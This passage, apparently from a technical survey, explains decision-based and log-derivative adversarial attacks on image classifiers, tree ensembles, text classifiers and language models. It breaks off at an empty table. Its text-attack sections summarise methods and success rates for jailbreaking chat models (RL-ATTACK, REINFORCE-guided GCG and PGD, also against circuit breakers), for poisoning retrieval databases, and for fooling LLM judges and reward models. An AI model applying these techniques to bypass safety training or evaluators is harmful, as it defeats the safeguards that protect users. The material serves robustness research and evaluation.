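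Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the attack converges to a point where the line to the original image is perpendicular to the boundary. This point may not be the closest adversarial example. The step size they use in practice, the current distance divided by $\sqrt t$, is just outside the range the theorem covers.

They compared the attack with Boundary Attack, a random walk that discards any step that loses the adversarial label, and with the boundary-distance attack described in the next part. The table gives median Euclidean distances from the original for 100 ImageNet images:

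| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 | 40.9 |
| Boundary distance | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 53.8 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.84 | 11.0 |

For these images, a distance of 0.84 means each pixel value typically changes by about half a brightness level out of 255, and 11.0 means about seven levels. HopSkipJumpAttack makes better use of its queries because unsuccessful copies also contribute to the estimate. Targeted attacks remain much harder. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack reached an average distance of 0.96 in targeted attacks on ImageNet, and HopSkipJumpAttack did not come close to that within 25,000 queries.

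### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng and colleagues search over directions instead of images. For a direction $\theta$, they define $g(\theta)$ as the distance the attacker must travel from the original image before the label changes. If the boundary is flat and 2 units away, a direction 60 degrees from the perpendicular reaches it after 4 units, and a direction at 59 degrees reaches it after 3.88. The label jumps at the boundary, but this distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can minimise it with an ordinary gradient estimate:

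$$\hat g=\frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u$$

Here $u$ is Gaussian noise and $\beta=0.005$. This is again a log-derivative estimate, now of the gradient of the smoothed distance, with $g(\theta)$ as the baseline. Cheng and colleagues average it over 20 directions at each step.

The attacker can't query $g$ directly. To measure it for a slightly altered direction, the attacker starts from the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, and then repeatedly halves the interval. For a distance of 4 and a tolerance of 0.0001, this takes about 11 queries, or 220 for the 20 directions. HopSkipJumpAttack would test 220 directions with the same number of queries.

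Repeatedly halving the interval gives a precise distance with few queries, which lets Cheng and colleagues prove a convergence rate. If the distance varies smoothly with the direction, the number of steps needed to bring the average squared gradient below $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $d/\varepsilon^2$. In their untargeted tests on ImageNet, the attack reached an average distance of 4.7 after about 127,000 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 6.0 after about 123,000. Chen and colleagues obtained a median of 2.7 for Boundary Attack after only 20,000 queries, so the ranking of the two older attacks seems to depend on the settings. HopSkipJumpAttack outperformed both at every query budget in the table.

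Later attacks use fewer queries per direction. Sign-OPT uses only one, at the current distance, to test whether the direction brings the boundary closer. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the original. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, so the attacker doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly. In tests on six image classifiers, this raised the success rate for a limited number of queries.

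### Why trees hide the next step

Adding a little noise to an input usually doesn't change the label a decision tree returns. Suppose a tree tests whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5 and the pixel is at 0.42. With $\sigma=0.001$, the threshold is 80 standard deviations away, so every noisy copy gets the same label and the gradient estimate is exactly zero once the attacker subtracts the baseline. The attacker can avoid this by starting at the decision boundary, but then learns only about the thresholds right next to the current point.

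A tree with two features shows how this can trap an attack. Suppose the original input is at $(0,0)$ and the tree returns the wrong label if the first feature exceeds 4, or if both features exceed 3. If an attacker at the corner $(3,3)$, 4.24 units from the original, reduces either feature, the tree returns the correct label again. A closer adversarial example lies just beyond $(4,0)$, but the path to it along the boundary passes through $(4,3)$, which is 5 units from the original. Testing points with small noise around the corner doesn't reveal that this path leads to a closer example.

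Label-only attacks also work on trees. Cheng and colleagues attacked boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, on MNIST. The average distance between the original and adversarial images fell from 0.61 after about 5,000 queries to 0.55 after 32,000. Even the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average distance of 0.99 to fool a neural network on the same task, so the boosted trees were easier to fool, although they were 98% accurate.

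Chen and colleagues tested a random forest that first turns each MNIST pixel black or white. With a cutoff of 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within a distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With a cutoff of 0.5, HopSkipJumpAttack took about 3,000 queries to reach a median distance of 3, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. The noise changes a typical pixel by less than 0.01, so it affects only the few pixels almost exactly at the cutoff. Affecting those few pixels was evidently enough to make progress, but the results don't show how close the perturbations were to the smallest possible.

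### Searching the leaves instead

A white-box attacker can use the structure of the trees to find smaller perturbations. The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* describes an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one for each tree. Inputs with the same list fill a box, and the point in that box closest to the original input is easy to calculate. Starting from an adversarial input, the attacker considers every valid list that differs in one tree, moves to the adversarial box closest to the original input, and repeats until none is closer. Moving between boxes can get past some of the corners where a search along the boundary gets stuck.

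Kantchelian's team introduced an attack that finds the exact minimum with mixed-integer linear programming. It represents the choice of leaf in each tree with yes-or-no variables, and a solver finds the best combination. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the attack can take up to an hour per example, which is too slow for adversarial training.

The next table compares average perturbation sizes in attacks on boosted trees. The size of a perturbation is the largest change to any feature, with features scaled from 0 to 1. HIGGS is a large particle physics dataset, and Cube is a random search that uses class scores.

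| Attack | Breast cancer | MNIST | HIGGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.258 | 0.195 | 0.009 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.256 | 0.117 | 0.012 |
| Cube | 0.530 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Leaf search | 0.235 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Exact minimum | 0.222 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

A researcher who tested the MNIST model with HopSkipJumpAttack alone would overestimate the size of the change needed to fool it by a factor of about eight. Leaf search came within a factor of about two of the minimum and took 0.24 seconds per example, against 375 seconds for the exact solver. On HIGGS, leaf search matched the minimum to three decimal places in 0.04 seconds, while the solver took 52 minutes.

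The gap between the perturbation an attack finds and the smallest one possible depends on the model. For MNIST trees trained to resist attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack's perturbations averaged 0.389, while the exact minimum was 0.270. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the exact perturbations as comparable in size to those from Cheng and colleagues' attack. That description fits the breast-cancer results above but not those for ordinary MNIST trees.

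Nearest-neighbour classifiers also allow exact attacks. With one neighbour, a new input gets the label of the closest training example, so the inputs closest to each example form a region with flat sides. If the input is at 0 on a line, with a "cat" example at $-1$ and a "dog" example at 3, the label changes at 1, halfway between the examples. In more dimensions, the attacker uses quadratic programming, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints, to find the nearest point in each region with a different label. The smallest of these distances is exactly the minimum change needed to reach a different label. The attack needs the training data but no queries.

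Using several neighbours makes the problem harder, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) calls the exact method of Yang's team intractable in this case and improves a gradient-based heuristic instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) reports more encouraging results for exact attacks, with a solver that is often faster than earlier attacks and can also certify that no perturbation below a certain size will change the label.

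### When the label itself is random

HopSkipJumpAttack assumes that the classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, tested what happens when this is false by replacing a small share of a network's answers with random wrong labels. The table gives the median result on 500 MNIST images, as the typical change per pixel in percent of the full brightness range:

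| Attack | No noise | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | Queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.46 | 15.58 | 15.84 | 27,561 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.61 | 2.16 | 3.67 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of three | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 42,009 |
| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17,856 |

When one answer in 20 was wrong, HopSkipJumpAttack's perturbations became about 3.5 times as large. The binary search for the boundary is especially fragile, because a wrong answer makes it discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary. An MNIST search takes about 15 queries. If half of them land on the original side, where any wrong label looks like a success, about one search in three contains a mistake. The attacker may then estimate a direction from a point far from the boundary, where the labels of the noisy copies differ only because of random errors.

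PopSkipJump replaces this search with a statistical one. It assumes the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images, with an unknown centre, steepness and error rate. After each answer, it updates its estimates of all three using Bayes' rule and makes the next query where the answer should be most informative. It stops searching when further search queries would save no more than an equal number of queries in estimating the direction.

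The attack then chooses how many noisy copies to use. It works out the expected cosine $C$ that HopSkipJumpAttack would achieve on a classifier without noise, and calculates the number of copies needed to match it. For a sharp boundary, the formula reduces to

$$n\approx\frac{C^2}{1-C^2}\cdot\frac{\pi(d-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta^2/\beta^2}}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the probability that a label puts an image on the wrong side of the boundary, $\beta$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Delta$ is the distance from the boundary. With no errors and an image exactly on the boundary, a 45-degree estimate needs $\pi(d-1)/2$ copies. This is about half the earlier count because using labels of $\pm1$ has the same effect as subtracting a baseline of one half. An error rate of 5% raises the number of copies by 23%, and an error rate of 25% quadruples it. An image one standard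 deviation from the boundary needs 2.7 times as many copies as one on the boundary.

Many random classifiers have no sharp boundary, because the probability of each label changes gradually. Very short noise vectors hardly change these probabilities, and vectors one-tenth as long require about 100 times as many samples. For a CIFAR-10 image, PopSkipJump therefore uses noise about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJumpAttack's. On ordinary networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that much longer noise did little harm if they relaxed the accuracy of the boundary search in proportion to the noise length. Chen and colleagues had found a best noise length when they varied only the noise.

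Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested networks with dropout, random input noise, random cropping, and labels drawn from the class probabilities. After the same number of steps, PopSkipJump's perturbations were about as small as HopSkipJumpAttack's on the network without randomness. They measured the distance to the point where the original and adversarial labels are equally likely, so an adversarial image could still receive its original label on some queries. PopSkipJump needed many more queries as the randomness increased, up to about a million at the highest levels. Repeating each HopSkipJumpAttack query and taking a majority vote needed orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump, although using the longer noise greatly narrowed the gap.

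The exact number of copies may not matter much. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJumpAttack's batch sizes by up to five on a classifier without noise, and the perturbation it reached for a given total number of queries hardly changed. PopSkipJump's advantage therefore probably comes more from its boundary search and longer noise vectors than from its formula for the sample count.

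## How does the estimator find adversarial text?

Text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't directly add Gaussian noise to it or change it in small steps, as they can with pixels. But the probability of choosing each token varies smoothly, which is all the log-derivative estimator requires. An attacker can use the estimator to train a language model that proposes edits to an input. If the attacked system generates text, the attacker can instead treat that text as the random outcome and adjust the prompt.

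Papers on text attacks usually speak of maximising a reward, which plays the same part as the loss in the earlier formulas.

### Training a model to propose edits

Let $A_\theta(x'\mid x)$ be the probability that the attacker's model, with parameters $\theta$, turns the text $x$ into $x'$. The reward $r(x')$ might be the drop in the classifier's confidence in the true class. For a model that writes one token at a time, the score function is a sum with one term for each token $t_j$, as it was for several gates:

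$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x')\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x')\sum_j\nabla_\theta\log A_\theta(t_j\mid x,t_{<j})\Big]$$

Here $t_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before position $j$. Every token shares the same reward, so if a rewrite changes three words and only one of them fools the classifier, the update makes all three more likely. The estimator needs many more samples to identify which word fooled the classifier.

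At each position, the model has one adjustable number per vocabulary word and converts these numbers into probabilities. If a word has probability $p$, its score is $1-p$ when the model draws it and $-p$ when the model draws another word. Each number changes in proportion to the reward times the word's score. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model draws the third, and the reward is 0.4. The third word's number then rises in proportion to $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, while the other two fall in proportion to 0.20 and 0.12.

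The number of samples needed depends on how widely the model spreads probability across words. If $M$ words are equally likely and the attacker subtracts the average reward, signal equals noise, by calculation, after $M-2$ samples. For one position and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, that is about 30,500 samples, but only 38 if the model has narrowed the choice to 40 plausible words. This favours starting from a language model that already gives high probability to words that fit. The model also keeps its learned updates from one text to the next, whereas an NES attack starts afresh on every image.

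Training stalls when almost every edit fails, because the rewards are then all the same. *RIPRAG* (2025) describes an attack that plants documents in the database of a question-answering system. To avoid stalling, it adds a reward for the document's similarity to the question, which still varies when no attack succeeds.

### From spam to paraphrases

In an early attempt, *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) trained a network to rewrite spam so that a filter would accept it. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier with 96% accuracy, added up evidence from individual words and ignored their order. The reward combined the filter's probability of "not spam" with the rewrite's similarity to the original, as measured by a separate network.

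The network learned to replace or delete words typical of spam, but the rewrites Wong showcased did not cross the filter's threshold of 0.5. In one example, the probability of "not spam" rose from about $4\times10^{-14}$ to $4\times10^{-10}$, a ten-thousandfold increase that added less than a billionth to the reward. A reward based on the logarithm of the probability would have risen by about 9, so the choice of reward probably made learning harder.

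With more training, the network learned to get a high reward by stringing together words from ordinary office email that kept nothing of the original message. Every run collapsed into repeated, nearly meaningless tokens within one to four passes through the data.

In *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022) started from a pre-trained paraphrase model instead. A paraphrase earned no reward if it failed any of several validity checks. They also penalized the model for drifting from the original paraphraser, which discourages strings of punctuation because the original almost never writes them. Training improved the attack's success rate in every setting they tried on two sentiment datasets. With the same computation, the trained model succeeded much more often than attacks that change individual tokens.

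### RL-ATTACK

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the estimator to small edits. Their attacker is built on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and they train only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. During training, the model replaces tokens at random positions, and the reward is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the true class. The team draws one altered text per original and subtracts no baseline, so the estimate is probably noisier than it needs to be.

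The finished attack uses a greedy search instead of sampling. It removes each token in turn to find the three that affect the classifier's output most, then tries the model's 40 most likely replacements for each. It keeps the replacements that lower the classifier's confidence most, and stops when the label changes or the query budget runs out. The log-derivative estimator therefore affects only which replacements the search tries.

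Chen and colleagues tested the attack on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They attacked BERT classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs. MNLI has two test sets. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK are older word-edit attacks that don't learn from the target.

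| Attack | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0% (13) | 0.9% (15) | 0.8% (16) |
| Same attack, untrained model | 5.7% (18) | 3.0% (14) | 2.1% (32) |
| TextFooler | 4.0% (60) | 9.6% (78) | 8.3% (86) |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.7% (16) | 7.9% (19) | 7.0% (24) |

Training removed about two-thirds of the correct answers that remained after the untrained attack. But the untrained version had already reduced accuracy to 6% or less, so BERT's existing knowledge and the greedy search account for most of the drop in accuracy. The query counts also leave out the queries used in training, which are worthwhile only if the attacker then attacks many texts.

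The method has an optional reward for preserving meaning, but the reported runs gave it no weight. The altered sentences still had similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.73, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.40 to 0.58 for the two older attacks, probably in large part because the method was limited to three edits. A similar sentence can still have a different correct answer, since changing one word can affect whether one sentence follows from another. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, used language models to check 7,802 altered inputs for this problem in a different set of tasks. They kept only 72% of the inputs overall, and 69% of those with synonym substitutions. Chen and colleagues report no such check, so in some of the attacks they count as successful, the classifier may have correctly answered a changed question.

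They also used the method to get chat models to answer requests they would normally refuse. To save money, they trained the attacker against Llama Guard 4, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and then tried the edits on three chat models. The table gives the share of responses that a judge still rated safe. PAIR is an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

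| Judge and target | RL-ATTACK | Untrained | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Llama 2 7B | 82.0% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.5% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama Guard, GPT-5.4-mini | 92.6% | 97.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama 2 7B | 81.0% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.0% | 61.5% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation, GPT-5.4-mini | 84.0% | 84.4% | 97.0% |

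Training helped in all six cases, but only the 19.5-point gain on GPT-3.5-Turbo is clearly larger than chance. The other five gains were about five points or less, with standard errors of 2.6 to 3.8 points.

It is also unclear how much the reward for fooling the classifier contributes to these results. Chen and colleagues trained the attacker with 99 combinations of settings and found no consistent advantage for any of them. Nine of these rewarded only similarity to the original. The comparison used 50 prompts, too few to detect small differences. Four versions of the attacker with the same result on those prompts left between 2% and 22% of responses safe on other data, so performance on the prompts was also a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

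### When the attacked model writes the answer

An attacker with white-box access to a language model can use the estimator on the model's own random choices. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, look for a prompt $\tilde x$ that makes harmful answers more likely. The model samples an answer $y$, and a judge, which is another language model, gives it a reward $R(y)$ between 0 and 1 for how harmful it is. The attacker solves

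$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(y\mid\tilde x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

If the judge's ratings are accurate probabilities, this average is the probability of a harmful answer. The judge reads the original request instead of the altered prompt, so the prompt can affect the reward only by changing the answer. The fixed-draw term is therefore zero, and the log-derivative term is the whole gradient:

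$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t\nabla_{\tilde x}\log P(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The attacker backpropagates through the attacked model to get the gradient of each log-probability, but needs only ratings from the judge. An earlier attack by Wichers et al. also backpropagated through the judge, using Gumbel-softmax.

The prompt is discrete too. Each token is represented by a row of zeros with a single one, and the attacker computes gradients as if these entries could take values between zero and one. Geisler and colleagues add their objective to two existing attacks that use such gradients. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tests 512 altered prompts at each step, and keeps the best. A version of PGD for text optimizes blends of tokens and converts the result back into real tokens.

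These attacks normally try to make the model begin with one fixed phrase that agrees to the request, but the model may still go on to give a harmless answer. Geisler and colleagues show a case where the opening had a probability above 60% but the full answer was harmless. In the estimator's terms, the usual objective uses a single sampled answer that never changes and always has a reward of 1.

Their version uses up to four answers at each step:

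- a seed, usually the fixed agreeable opening, which the model continues;
- one randomly sampled answer;
- the greedy answer, made by taking the most likely token at each position;
- the most likely harmful answer seen so far, once the attack has produced one.

Each answer's weight is its reward minus the leave-one-out baseline, which is the average reward of the other answers. With rewards of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.9, the weights are 0.20, $-0.47$, $-0.47$ and 0.73, so the attack makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. If all the rewards were equal, the weights would be zero and the attack would have no direction to move in, so the team adds a small constant to the baseline. The attack then moves away from the answers when all four are harmless and towards them when all four are harmful.

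The next table gives success rates on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A judge scored one greedily decoded answer to each request.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, sampled answers | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
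| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

With 200 requests, chance can shift a rate by three or four points, so most of these gains are much too large to be luck. But each step takes longer with the new objective. A GCG step took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds with the fixed opening. When the two were given equal running time on Llama 3 8B, the new objective was still ahead at most time limits.

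Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers. The attack's success rate rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when they used successful answers from the unprotected model as seeds, but this figure covers only requests on which the attack had already worked against the unprotected model. Counting the other requests as failures would lower it to about 37%.

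### Which part of the method helps?

A better fixed opening can account for much of the improvement on the unprotected model. AdvPrefix, a method from Zhu's team, generates openings suited to a particular model. With GCG, the results were:

| Opening | Objective | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed opening | 35% | 2% |
| AdvPrefix | Fixed opening | 70% | 14% |
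| Standard | Sampled answers | 73% | 23% |
| AdvPrefix | Sampled answers | 81% | 48% |

On the unprotected model, changing the opening helped almost as much as changing the objective. The evidence for the new objective is much stronger on the protected model, where it raised success from 14% to 48% with the same openings.

Geisler and colleagues then added the four answers one at a time on Llama 3 8B. The fixed opening alone gave a success rate of 35%. Adding a random answer gave 36%, and extending the opening to the length of the other answers gave 34%. Adding the stored harmful answer raised the rate to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. They ran such tests on 50 requests, where chance can shift a rate by about seven points, so 34%, 35% and 36% are indistinguishable.

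Of the four answers, only the random one resembles an ordinary Monte Carlo sample, and on its own it did not help. Early in an attack, almost all answers are refusals, so a single draw would rarely be harmful. The stored answer helps because the attack can keep using a rare success after finding it. In one example, a random answer was harmful at step 7 and entered the set, and by step 17 the greedy answer was harmful too. The greedy answer may have another advantage because the final test scores a greedy answer.

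Choosing answers this way makes the gradient estimate biased. A correct importance weight would multiply a hand-picked answer's contribution by the answer's probability. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with probability one half, its probability is about $8\times10^{-31}$, so it would have almost no effect. Geisler and colleagues note that importance sampling could remove much of the bias, but they kept the simpler estimate because it worked. The method is therefore better described as a search guided by the log-derivative formula than as an unbiased gradient estimate.

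The gradient mattered less than the new objective. GCG uses an objective twice, first to shortlist replacement tokens and then to choose the best of the 512 altered prompts. The attack was strong even when the shortlist used the gradient of the fixed opening and only the final choice used the new objective. Random replacements also beat ordinary GCG by a large margin when the final choice used the new objective.

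The log-derivative idea still plays a part in that choice. For each altered prompt, the attack computes

$$\sum_i w_i\log P(y_i\mid\tilde x)$$

with the answers $y_i$ and weights $w_i$ held fixed. Comparing this sum between two prompts measures how a real token replacement changes the log-probabilities, whereas the gradient only predicts the change from a slope. A prediction based on slopes can be poor when the smallest possible step is a whole token.

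*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) repeatedly picks the most promising answer as its only target, and it clearly beat a REINFORCE attack with the same budget. This result also suggests that a good target matters more than averaging over answers.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

An attack that maximises a judge's rating may find answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. The GCG experiments used the same judge for the rewards and the final scores, while the PGD experiments used a smaller judge for the rewards. In the PGD experiments, scoring the first 128 tokens of each answer with the larger judge instead of the smaller one lowered the success rate by an average of 13 points for the new objective and 3 points for the fixed opening. Part of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the judge used for the rewards.

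On Llama 3 8B, the effect was large enough to reverse the ranking. The new objective succeeded on 60% of requests and the fixed opening on 59% according to the smaller judge, but on 48% and 55% according to the larger one. The new objective was ahead again, by 69% to 57%, when the larger judge scored answers of up to 512 tokens.

The ratings also give the attack little guidance, because they are usually close to 0 or 1. GCG therefore also collects ratings for the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer, so that a harmful beginning counts.

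A rating can drift far from what it is meant to measure. In an extreme case, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker whose text all passed through a fixed random permutation that turned it into nonsense. A reward model, which grades the quality of answers, rated 1.1% of this text above a reference answer from GPT-5 at the start of training and all of it by the end. Geisler and colleagues had more protection against this because their attack could change only the prompt, and the attacked model wrote the answers. They found no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples.

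People disagree with automatic judges more often than earlier validation suggested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with thousands of human ratings of answers from attacked models, including answers produced with Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. People rated only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so these cases were harder than usual, but an attack's reported successes come from this same group. The paper classes Geisler and colleagues' attack as "explicit judge hacking" because it optimises the judge's rating directly, although it isn't intended to fool the judge.

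Repeated sampling can inflate success rates without any optimisation. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who draws 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Sampling also finds real successes, since a prompt that produces a harmful answer 2% of the time has an 87% chance of producing at least one in 100 draws.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) added repeated sampling to five attacks, including Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG. Success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation. Many common ways of optimising the prompt barely changed how harmful the answers were, so some of the success that papers attribute to optimisation may come from drawing more answers. The paper also tested an objective that makes the model's first token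 as unpredictable as possible, which encourages varied answers. This objective needs no judge during optimisation, and the attacker can differentiate it without sampling.

### Classifiers that reason before giving a verdict

Some classifiers write out their reasoning before they choose a class. The attacker already knows the correct class, so they can check whether the verdict is wrong without a judge. The gradient is harder to estimate because the reasoning is random and depends on the input. It has a fixed-draw term, which measures the input's effect on the verdict with the reasoning held fixed, and a log-derivative term, which measures the input's effect through the reasoning. The reasoning has often settled the verdict by the time it ends, in which case the fixed-draw term is almost zero. Long reasoning and rare wrong verdicts both make the log-derivative term hard to estimate.

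Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, met a similar difficulty when they attacked chat models trained to reason about safety before answering. They judged that aiming GCG at the answer after the reasoning would require too much computation and too large a search, so they aimed it at the start of the reasoning. Sampling complete responses and rewarding the final answer would avoid fixing the reasoning in advance, but it would take a lot of computation. The models' reasoning averaged 290 to 457 tokens, depending on the type of request, whereas Geisler and colleagues cut off each sampled answer at 128 tokens during optimisation.

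Kim and colleagues' GCG attack often worked by disrupting the reasoning. Under this attack, only 69% of their main model's responses contained the marker that ends the reasoning. Of these, 93% were safe, compared with 84% of the responses without the marker. PAIR, which can only rewrite the request, left the marker in 99.9% of responses, and 94% of those were safe. Both attacks targeted chat models with 1.5 billion parameters, and neither used the log-derivative estimator, so the results don't show how well the estimator would work against a classifier that reasons.

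Language models that act as judges are a closer match because they return a verdict. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) attacked a set of judges that included models specialised for reasoning, and found that judges remained vulnerable. One of the strongest attacks inserted fake reasoning into the text under evaluation, a fixed manipulation that needed no gradient estimate.

A black-box attacker could train a model against such a classifier to propose edits, or search for edits directly, but would have to allow for verdicts that vary even when the input doesn't change. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time on an unaltered input. An attacker who tries 50 useless edits, with one query each, will almost certainly see at least one wrong verdict. The attacker therefore has to query each promising edit repeatedly and compare the classifier's error rate on the edited input with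 its error rate on the original.

Hu and colleagues measured how often edited text changed the decisions of Jev, a model that returns decisions with probabilities and writes no reasoning. Repeating identical requests changed only 0.17% of its correct decisions. In a sample of 465 attacks, using a language model's first suggested edit changed 13.1% of correct decisions, and a search guided by Jev's returned probabilities raised this to 43.2%. In each round of the search, the language model proposed a batch of edits, the search kept the best one, and the language model received the results before proposing the next batch. The search didn't estimate gradients. Inserting a flawed argument for the wrong answer, without any instruction to Jev, changed 77.2% of decisions. The same kind of argument might also mislead a classifier that writes out its reasoning, but measuring the effect would take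 more queries if that classifier's decisions varied more than Jev's across identical requests.

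## What do gradient-free attacks reveal about defences?

A defence that stops PGD may have removed adversarial examples or only masked the gradient. Researchers run gradient-free attacks to find out which.

### When the weaker attacker wins

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and can also backpropagate. The best gradient attack should therefore succeed at least as often as one that only queries the classifier. If the gradient-free attack succeeds more often, it has found adversarial examples that the gradient did not lead to.

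*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises making this comparison image by image, because averages can hide the problem. Suppose PGD fools 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack fools 50. These averages look normal, but if PGD failed on 20 of those 50 images, the two attacks together fool 80. The classifier's accuracy under attack is then at most 20%, not the 40% measured with PGD alone.

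Thermometer encoding, a defence from Buckman's team, showed this warning sign. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack. Adversarial images made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, and Athalye and colleagues took the difference as evidence that the white-box attack was failing.

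Masking can also arise without any non-differentiable step. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a network trained only against the fast gradient sign method, with a limit of 16/255 per pixel. Its accuracy was 71% on ordinary images and 88.5% under the attack it had trained on, but 0% under PGD. On masked networks like this one, the loss rises sharply close to the image and then falls, so the gradient is correct at the image but a single long step overshoots the peak. *DRIFT* (2025) checks a defence by comparing its gradients with finite differences over steps of 0.01 or less. This check can catch a wrongly computed gradient, but may miss one that is correct at the image and misleading further out.

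### The SPSA estimator

The gradient-free attack most closely associated with this test is SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a method that James Spall published in 1992. The attacker changes every pixel at once by $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, choosing each sign at random, and then queries the opposite pattern:

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\delta v_i)-L(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

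Every entry of $v_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so dividing the difference by each entry, as Spall's method does, gives the same result as multiplying by it. With Gaussian entries, division would fail because values near zero would produce enormous estimates.

The formula has the same form as the Gaussian log-derivative estimate with antithetic pairs, and it is about as accurate when the loss is nearly linear. With $n$ pairs, its mean squared error is $(d-1)\|g\|^2/n$, compared with $(d+1)\|g\|^2/n$ for Gaussian noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d-1$ is 3,071 and $d+1$ is 3,073.

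SPSA is derived differently, though, as a finite-difference method. Its noise always equals $\pm\delta$, so it has no density and therefore no score function, and the set of points it can reach moves with the input. For each pixel, the expected estimate is the central difference averaged over random changes to all the other pixels. For the one-number step classifier at $x=-1$, every sample gives 0 when $\delta=0.5$ and $1/3$ when $\delta=1.5$, whereas Gaussian noise can cross the step whatever its standard deviation. This difference rarely matters for images, because the distance a noise pattern moves the image towards a boundary is usually a sum over thousands of pixels, which is close to Gaussian.

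### Five defences under stronger attacks

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA to re-examine published defences. They estimated each gradient from a batch of 8,192 samples and took up to 100 steps, with the Carlini–Wagner margin as the loss. For differentiable defences, they computed gradients directly instead. They limited perturbations to 2/255 per pixel on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

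| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy, original type of test | Accuracy, new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
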